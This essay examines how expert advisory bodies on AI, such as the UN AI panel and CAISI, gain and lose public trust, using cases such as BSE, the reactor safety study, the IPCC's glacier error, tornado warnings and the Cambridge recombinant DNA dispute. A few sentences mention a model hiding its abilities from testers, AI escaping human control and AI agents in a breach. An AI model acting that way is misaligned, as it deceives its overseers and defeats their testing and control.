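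Even these protections may not hold. At the appeal in October 2026, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The lawsuit stopped the takeover, at least for a time, but the order has also stopped the committee from working. A government lawyer told the court that Kennedy was holding back new appointments because a judge might block those too, as Raymond reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). When the health department asked for new nominations in late October, the committee hadn't met since December 2025, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, from the news outlet of an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair.

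### The US government and AI experts

The Trump administration runs one AI body and has argued against another, the UN AI panel, which it can't control. The UN General Assembly would probably have appointed the panel's forty members without a vote in February 2026, but the United States asked for one. The members were approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. About 70 of the 193 member states didn't vote at all.

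The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel can't regulate anything, so her objection applies more to the UN's ambitions for AI governance than to the panel. She also gave no scientific reason to doubt what the forty experts might write. Voters who rely on her objection learn that their government dislikes the panel, but not whether the panel is reliable.

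Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, whom he linked to a state-owned bank. The British representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such a procedure in July.

President Trump went further on 14 September and attacked the warnings themselves. He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports. He was responding to calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. In another post he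 blamed the "hoax" on Democrats and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam", according to indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*.

Trump doesn't mention the UN panel or CAISSI in the posts, but he tells his supporters what to think of anyone who reports a serious risk. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, offered a milder version. He told reporters that Trump meant only that people are "not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Most of the experts Trump was attacking would agree with that.

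The government's next actions fit poorly with calling the danger a "hoax". On 29 September, AP reported, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. In October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. A Republican who follows the president closely has therefore heard both that the danger is invented and that it needs auditors and a senior official.

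CAISI is the AI body most exposed to what happened to ACIP, because the government appoints its leaders and can replace them at will. The Federal Advisory Committee Act wouldn't protect it, since that law covers committees with members from outside the government and CAISI is a government office. Nobody has shown that officials have altered its findings. But if they did, the AI field would have no equivalent of the medical societies. The academy of pediatrics could publish rival advice because vaccine studies are public and its members treat children every day. An AI society would need the developers' permission to test unreleased models before it could contradict CAISI.

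### How far Americans divide by party over AI

Americans in both parties worry about AI, but Democrats now worry more. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several risks in October 2026. The table uses figures from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Share who say this | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
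|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 |

The parties differed most on inequality, which they argued about long before AI. Majorities of both saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs. They also differed on extinction, but most people in both parties didn't call that risk high.

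Other polls from the same weeks also found that the parties differ more over what to do about AI than over whether to worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, that AI is developing too fast. Most people in both parties wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey for Politico of 2,064 adults, grouped by their 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of voters on the left wanted to pause development, compared with 44% on the right.

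Politico's survey ran from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before Trump's "hoax" posts and others after. The survey can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind. The October polls asked different questions, so a wider gap in one of them might come from the wording.

The partisan gap in worry about AI seems to have reversed since 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were worried about AI, and 61% of Americans considered it a threat to humanity, according to The Messenger's *Poll*. Trump's posts can't be the whole reason for the reversal. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, and by 13 points among liberals. Some people may also worry more about a powerful technology when they dislike the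 president. If so, part of the gap could close or reverse under the next president.

### Whether AI is following climate's path

Trump clearly wants his supporters to put AI in the same category as climate change. He used the same word for both and blamed the same party. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI, as they are about climate. Bernie Sanders, a senator who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, a campaign that Democrats visibly led could do as much as Trump's posts to turn Republicans against AI experts.

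For now, though, few people think either party is better at handling AI, according to the AP-NORC poll. About half of Republicans thought development was going too fast, even though their president was telling them the opposite. The 16-point gap on extinction is also less than half the gap Gallup found in 2008 on whether global warming had begun, although the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

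Opinion on AI risk has probably begun to polarize, as opinion on climate change did. The question for expert bodies is whether trust in AI scientists is polarizing too, which is unknown. Americans' ratings of these scientists had little to do with ideology in February 2025, but that was long before the "hoax" posts. Annenberg could find out whether this has changed by repeating its questions. A fall in Republicans' ratings alone would be a much clearer warning of polarization than a fall in the average.

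The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is widespread distrust of technology companies. Only a third of Americans have confidence in those companies' leaders, so the distrust cannot be confined to one party. In the climate dispute, oil companies mostly backed the sceptics, which gave people who distrusted them a reason to side with the scientists. AI executives disagree about the risk, so someone who distrusts all of them may discount Amodei's warnings as readily as the reassurances of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who agrees with Trump that the alarm is excessive.

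An expert body that people saw as independent of the industry could therefore appeal to both parties. But voters can distrust the industry without agreeing on whom to rely on instead. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

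## Reassurances and warnings that prove wrong

Politicians can tell people what to think of an expert body, but events can also show that the body was wrong. A panel may have to explain why a technology it called safe was involved in an accident, or why a disaster it predicted never happened.

### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust grows slowly and that a single mistake can destroy it. He and his colleagues had 103 people read 45 short news items about a nuclear power plant, such as that it kept good records or that someone had falsified them. Participants said how much each item would change their trust in the plant's managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, good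 news raised trust by 3.07 and bad news lowered it by 4.73.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of news items, since falsifying records is a scandal but people already expect good record-keeping. Good policies, such as careful staff training, raised trust by 3.64, compared with 2.50 for specific good events. So an AI panel might gain more trust from a standing rule to correct its errors in public than from one accurate finding.

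People's existing opinion of an industry also affects how they respond to good and bad news about it. In a later experiment, Eiser and White described the same six good and six bad events as happening in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, the second of which participants liked better. Bad news had more effect than good news when the industry was nuclear power, and less when it was pharmaceuticals.

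This makes some of the other evidence for Slovic's claim ambiguous. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had more effect than good news, but the British public was already hostile to such food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), by Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply in which people's reactions depended on their initial trust as well as on the type of news.

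Even a disaster may not change many minds. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living near a British nuclear plant shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones well.

If these results carry over to AI, a mistake by the UN AI panel would damage its legitimacy most among people who already distrust AI scientists. It is harder to predict how the many people with no opinion of these scientists would react.

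### British beef, 1989 to 1996

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, whether BSE threatened people. None of them had worked on this kind of disease. In February 1989 they reported that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

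For years ministers and officials repeated the conclusion and mostly left out the warning. In November 1989 the government banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food, which went further than Southwood's group had advised. But in May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten unusually young patients had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, most likely caught from cattle. The disease has since killed 178 people in the UK.

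In October 2000, an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the British government hadn't deliberately lied about mad cow disease but had followed a policy of "sedation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. Ministers wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, and they believed their own reassurances. That belief also weakened the controls, because many of the people who had to enforce the offal ban didn't think lives depended on it. In 1995, inspectors were still finding spinal cord on carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as clean.

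The inquiry held advisers responsible too. According to The Independent, it said that a committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming people, as had happened repeatedly. When scientists soften a finding to avoid panic, ministers cannot tell how worried the scientists are. The Lancet's editorial *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* singled out the government's misuse of expert committees as one of the report's most important subjects.

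Public argument didn't cause this failure. Southwood's group had published its warning, and outside critics kept reminding people of the danger. In 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey called for the slaughter of infected herds, and a parliamentary committee dismissed him as a sensationalist. He was right that people could catch the disease, but he and others feared far more deaths than there have been. *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* (Ghani et al., 2000) estimated that there would eventually be between 63 and 136,000 cases. That range reflected the uncertainty at the time, and the number of cases has so far stayed within it, but a newspaper that printed only the upper figure would have falsely alarmed its readers.

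How much trust scientists lost is uncertain. The inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and had less confidence in what the government said about risk. The polling company Ipsos found that 63% of Britons trusted scientists to tell the truth in 1997 and 80% in 2016. Ipsos hadn't asked about scientists before 1997, so the figures can't show a fall, but they do show that BSE didn't permanently reduce trust in scientists generally.

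The ministry that handled BSE was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farmers. The US government's centre for testing AI models has a similar conflict, because it also represents American interests against regulation abroad.

### The reactor safety study

WASH-1400, the US reactor safety study, made a different mistake. Its engineers, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how likely accidents were before any American commercial reactor had suffered a major one. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed safety system to its possible causes.

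Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they will occur together once in a million years. But if a fire that happens once in 10,000 years would both cause a leak and destroy the cables to the cooling system, the accident is about 100 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability is hard to estimate.

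Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final report in October 1975, was more reassuring in a press release, where it put the chance that a reactor accident would kill any given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. The NRC also said it had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft.

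Critics thought the team had evaded many of the comments. Some of the criticism had come from the government's own reactor regulators, who had commented at length on the draft in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in July 1977 the NRC set up an outside review. The seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. One worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and another, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with confidence that meltdowns were very rare.

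Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. They couldn't tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated the risk through its treatment of common-cause failures, and overestimated it by ignoring how well operators can improvise in an emergency. Lewis stressed on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group was sure only that the results were uncertain.

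Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary, the part most politicians and members of the public read. The summary said too little about the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the NRC that it wasn't really a summary and that the team had written it to tell the public that reactors were safe. The rest of the report was so hard to follow that outsiders couldn't check it properly.

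The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the summary and called the study's overall risk estimate unreliable. The commission also admitted that the peer review had been inadequate, and decided to send out the study only with Lewis's report. In reply to a letter that month, the NRC correctly denied that it had withdrawn support for WASH-1400 as a whole, though few people would have noticed the distinction.

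Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its policy in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*. By the time of the accident, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years, so Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time. A single accident doesn't disprove such an estimate, but it makes a higher one more plausible.

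Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. Besides misleading the public, the reassuring summary therefore drew attention away from the study's most useful finding.

As with BSE, open criticism exposed the error. It could have done so sooner if the report had been readable, because 1,800 pages of comments are little use when nobody can follow the calculations. Whether the NRC's admission reduced trust in the agency is unknown, because the accident followed so soon that polls couldn't separate their effects.

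### The IPCC in 2009 and 2010

The IPCC's crisis began in November 2009 with the theft of the East Anglia emails, which embarrassed scientists who had written parts of the IPCC's reports. An actual mistake then emerged in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, which had said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The glaciers were too thick to melt that fast.

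The IPCC's 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 took its date from a WWF campaign document that relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Some reviewers had queried the passage before publication, and the InterAcademy Council found in its 2010 review that the authors hadn't dealt adequately with their comments. When an Indian government paper disputed that the glaciers were melting that fast, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the claim two months later, in January 2010.

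Critics who used the emails to allege fraud were attacking sound science, so any trust they destroyed was mostly trust the scientists deserved. The critics of the glacier date, by contrast, had found an error that the IPCC's own reviewers had failed to get corrected, and the IPCC chairman's contempt for them made the correction more humiliating. The InterAcademy Council considered the assessments successful overall, but its recommendations included stronger checks on how authors answer reviewers and on sources that haven't been peer reviewed.

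The best evidence on trust comes from the United States. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2013) compares national surveys from late 2008 and around the start of 2010. The share of Americans who believed the world was warming fell from 71% to 57%. Trust in scientists for information about warming fell by less than ten points, to about 74%, and remained higher than trust in any other source. Most of the loss of trust was among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, which fits the experiments on prior attitudes.

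The emails can't explain all of this. The country was in a deep recession for much of the period, and *Declining public concern about climate change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) attributes the fall in concern mostly to the economy. Few Americans had followed the affair closely. *Public interest in climate change over the past decade* (Anderegg and Goldsmith, 2014) found that web searches about the emails halved roughly every six days. By September 2012, belief in warming was back to 70%, though belief may recover even if trust in scientists does not.

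The UN AI panel might not recover from an error as well as the IPCC did. The IPCC had published four major assessments over nearly twenty years before the crisis, so people could weigh one false date against a long record. The AI panel has one preliminary report and a few briefs.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An advisory panel can miss a danger, as the BSE advisers did, or raise false alarms by warning too readily. Unless its methods improve, making one of these mistakes less often usually means making the other more often.

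Suppose an expert panel assesses 100 AI models, 10 of which are dangerous. Its tests are imperfect, so it must decide how much evidence it needs before it warns governments.

| Evidence needed | Dangerous models it warns about | Dangerous models it misses | Safe models it warns about | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 1 | 27 | 75% |
| A lot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

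If the panel warns on only a little evidence, it misses four fewer dangerous models but raises 22 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 5.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm (22 / 4). The ratio is surely much higher for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it may be lower for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

A cautious panel will therefore often be wrong even when it is doing its job well. But the example leaves out the effect of false alarms on the panel's reputation. If governments tire of them and start to ignore the panel, they will act on fewer of its correct warnings too. The cautious panel prevents more harm than the stricter one only if governments act on more than five in nine of its warnings. Below that rate, they would deal with fewer than the five dangerous models that the stricter panel finds.

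Eiser and White tested how such mistakes affect trust. They described eight events at a nuclear plant to about 64 people. The managers correctly detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly gave the all-clear, and in each case were either open with the public or not. Trust rose by 0.22 points on average when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they weren't. Whether they were right made little difference overall, mainly because an openly admitted false alarm raised trust even more than a danger they detected and made public.

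Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted having ignored signs of the corrosion that led to a toxic leak. Eiser and White mistakenly report an average of −1.96 for missed dangers and all-clears together. Their other averages imply about −0.96, so the penalty for insufficient caution was smaller than it looks.

Participants in Eiser and White's study only imagined the events, and evacuating a plant because of a faulty alarm is a brief inconvenience. An AI panel whose false alarm delayed a useful medicine for a year might get less sympathy. Eiser and White also point out that they tested single events, and that people who forgive one false alarm may not forgive several.

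### Whether people ignore warnings after false alarms

The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue them often and everyone soon finds out whether they were right. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in recent decades have been false (first row of the table). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people, after allowing for its strength and other differences.

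*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false had little to do with the actual rate in their county. If they didn't know the rate was high, something about those places other than people learning to ignore warnings may explain part of their behaviour.

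False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) found that a recent false alarm had little influence on whether coastal residents left when the next hurricane came. Evacuation orders are rarer than tornado warnings, and residents can watch the storm for days and judge the danger for themselves.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was more or less prone to false alarms. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions. A panel that says how likely a danger is may therefore lose less trust when it turns out to be wrong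 than one that only says whether to worry.

A stated probability makes clear what would count as an error. If a panel correctly gives each of ten separate dangers a 10% chance, about nine won't happen. Those nine warnings weren't errors, though critics could call them false alarms. If all ten dangers happened, the panel would have badly underestimated the risks.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour, while people can argue for decades about whether a warning that AI may escape human control was mistaken. A warning that works can also look mistaken. If a government makes a company fix a dangerous model because of a panel's warning, no harm occurs, and someone will say the panel exaggerated.

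### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of doing so by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

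The statistician Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022) that professional forecasters had expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a set of hard school mathematics problems by June 2022. The best system scored 50%.

Experts have overestimated how soon AI would perform well outside tests. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists, and Hinton told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Since he advises the International AI Safety Report, its critics can use his forecast against it.

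Experts made a similar error in predicting the results of a trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half of them, chosen at random. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that the tools would save nearly 40% of the programmers' time. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools. The trial was small, and the result applies to the tools of early 2025.

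These cases suggest that experts expect AI to do well-defined tasks later than it does and to change people's work sooner than it does. A few examples can't establish this pattern, but it has a plausible explanation. A mathematics problem has one right answer, while a radiologist's job also includes talking to patients, advising surgeons and taking legal responsibility. A panel that predicts job losses directly from test scores could make both errors in the same report.

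AI's best-known false alarm came from a company, OpenAI, which in February 2019 held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who think warnings about AI are marketing still cite the episode. OpenAI explained its reversal in public, as the managers in Eiser and White's experiment did, but it had also gained publicity from the original warning, which made it easier to suspect its motives.

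The official panels have so far made few forecasts that anyone could check. Nearly any outcome would fit one of the International AI Safety Report's four scenarios for 2030. The UN AI panel's warning that safeguards can't keep pace had no date or probability, so it would have been hard to call wrong if the year had been quiet. It looked prescient three weeks later, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The panel could publish a few dated probabilities with each annual report, such as the chance of another breach by AI agents within twelve months, and list the previous year's results next to them. It would sometimes look foolish, but readers could learn how far to rely on its other judgements.

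## When public participation strengthens expert advice

Outside critics exposed the flaws in the American reactor safety study, and the IPCC could have avoided its mistake about Himalayan glaciers by answering its own reviewers properly. Some philosophers and social scientists conclude from such cases that people have good reason to rely on experts only if others are free to challenge those experts.

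### Why criticism might give experts authority

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions, which scientists rarely notice if all their colleagues share them. A panel of machine-learning researchers might assume, for instance, that a model that excels in medical exams would be useful in a hospital. A nurse who has watched doctors ignore the model's alerts would question that. Longino therefore thinks objectivity depends on how well a community criticises itself, not only on how careful each scientist is. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she sets four conditions for this. Scientists need public places to criticise each other and shared standards for judging the criticism. They must also change their views when the criticism is good, and must not dismiss critics for lacking status.

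Longino was thinking mostly of criticism from other scientists. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, looked at what happens when companies, campaigners and courts join in. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examines the scientists who advise American regulators on chemicals and medicines. These advisers often have to reach a view before anyone has settled the right methods, so an opponent can nearly always find an assumption to attack. Jasanoff found that courtroom-style disputes tended to undermine studies without settling anything, but leaving the matter to scientists didn't satisfy the losers either. Committees did better when several rounds of review let scientists and officials negotiate what counted as good evidence and where science stopped.

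The political theorist Alfred Moore extends the argument to citizens who will never read an expert report. In *Critical Elitism*, he argues that experts' authority depends on public judgement where there are "live possibilities for protest, opposition and scrutiny". If campaigners and rival scientists could have objected to a report but didn't, their silence gives citizens a reason to believe it.

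How strongly a lack of protest supports trust in a report depends on the critics. Suppose one in five reports contains a serious error, and critics would find and publicise 80% of these errors but never attack a sound report. A report that draws no protest then has only about a 5% chance of a serious error (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8)). If nobody was able to check the report, the chance stays at 20% despite the lack of protest. But if the critics also attack half of all sound reports, the chance falls only to 9% without a protest and rises only to 29% with one. Moore's argument works best when critics sometimes hold back, and such critics may be rare in the dispute over AI.

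### Two reasons for doubt

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept that involving more people can make technical decisions more legitimate, but they worry about how far participation should go, because they don't think everyone's technical judgement is equally good. They would include people with relevant experience, whatever their qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, hill farmers in Cumbria knew more than the government's scientists about how their sheep grazed, which affected how much radioactive caesium the animals took in. A London commuter had no such knowledge, though she had as much right as the farmers to a say in how much contamination to allow in food.

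On this view, the nurse belongs in a technical discussion of hospital AI, but most people can't help determine whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. Jasanoff replied that somebody has to choose the question first, and that this choice isn't technical. For example, experts who ask only whether a laboratory is safe have already chosen to leave out the question of who needs it.

Gil Eyal, another sociologist, doubts that either closing expert advice to outsiders or opening it to them restores trust for long. In *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019), he argues that because governments rely on science for so many decisions, everyone with a stake in those decisions tries to influence the science. The dependence and the interference "constantly feed off and amplify one another" (quoted in al-Gharbi 2020). When officials keep a dispute among approved experts, outsiders suspect them of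 hiding something, but letting more people in starts a new dispute over who counts as an expert. His argument is plausible, but a government can't use it to judge which approach does less harm.

Genetic engineering is a useful comparison because scientists first tried to settle questions about its risks among themselves, and an American city then tried to do so in public.

### The closed meeting at Asilomar

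In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the technique, known as recombinant DNA, might create dangerous germs. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria.

The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Berg drew up the final guest list himself. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the conference ended. On the third day the participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, said that such decisions "must not be made without public participation".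 The participants didn't formally discuss the letter.

A few lawyers also spoke. One, Alexander Capron, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they warned the scientists to take the lead in being careful, or less sympathetic outsiders would step in. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on this agreement, which set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4.

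When many of the leaders returned to Asilomar twenty-five years later, they agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The organisers had set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, for example. This made agreement possible in three and a half days but left out much of what other people wanted to discuss.

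### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

People who lived near the laboratories weren't party to the agreement reached at Asilomar. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and in February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classifieds of a local newspaper. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA. Few people came, but several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and in June the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story about "Biohazards at Harvard".

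The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought Harvard for years. He called public hearings, where he asked why the university wanted to do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

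The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members, and in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) he explained why he had rejected two obvious methods. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutrals. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any without "preconceived views", because the scientists' own dispute had brought the issue to the council. He instead chose residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital and an infectious-disease doctor. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired the board by the time it reported. The board also included Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist close to Science for the People, so it wasn't wholly free of earlier sympathies.

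Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The members could hire consultants with his approval, request laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were mostly laypeople, and their role was only advisory.

They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler writes that they acted as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". They can't have applied that standard literally, because in January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead.

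Their approval required scientists to follow the NIH guidelines and, for all P3 experiments, to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board borrowed the rule on weakened bacteria from a study at the University of Michigan. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought these precautions would be enough even for P4 experiments. The laypeople were therefore more cautious than many scientists, but they chose among experts' proposals rather than inventing their own.

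Meselson nevertheless praised the board's work. So did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research and had just lost the argument. He said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

In February the council unanimously adopted the recommendations, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted with the others but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The new law banned P4 research and created a five-member committee to oversee the rest.

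The public process also overlooked a major risk, deliberate misuse. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that nearly all of the debate was about accidents and that people ignored misuse. The scientists at Asilomar had also left it out, so bringing in laypeople didn't correct the omission.

### What happened to biotechnology in Cambridge

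The city's caution hindered some scientists. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard was so worried about delays that he took some of his gene-cloning work to a British military laboratory.

Companies later found the rules useful. When Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, looked for an American site in 1980, its enquiry revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 law a year after passing it. Biogen helped the city write a new one. Its finance chief preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because Cambridge had already been through its dispute and nobody knew what the others would do. The Genetics Institute, another new company, chose a building in Somerville, which had no such law. Some 200 residents came to a meeting about the plan, the city refused a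 permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world.

It is hard to say how much of this the review board achieved, because Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Cambridge badly needed jobs and tax revenue. By 1982 even Vellucci wanted the companies. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that the mayor privately promised to "roast" him at a public hearing but told him not to worry.

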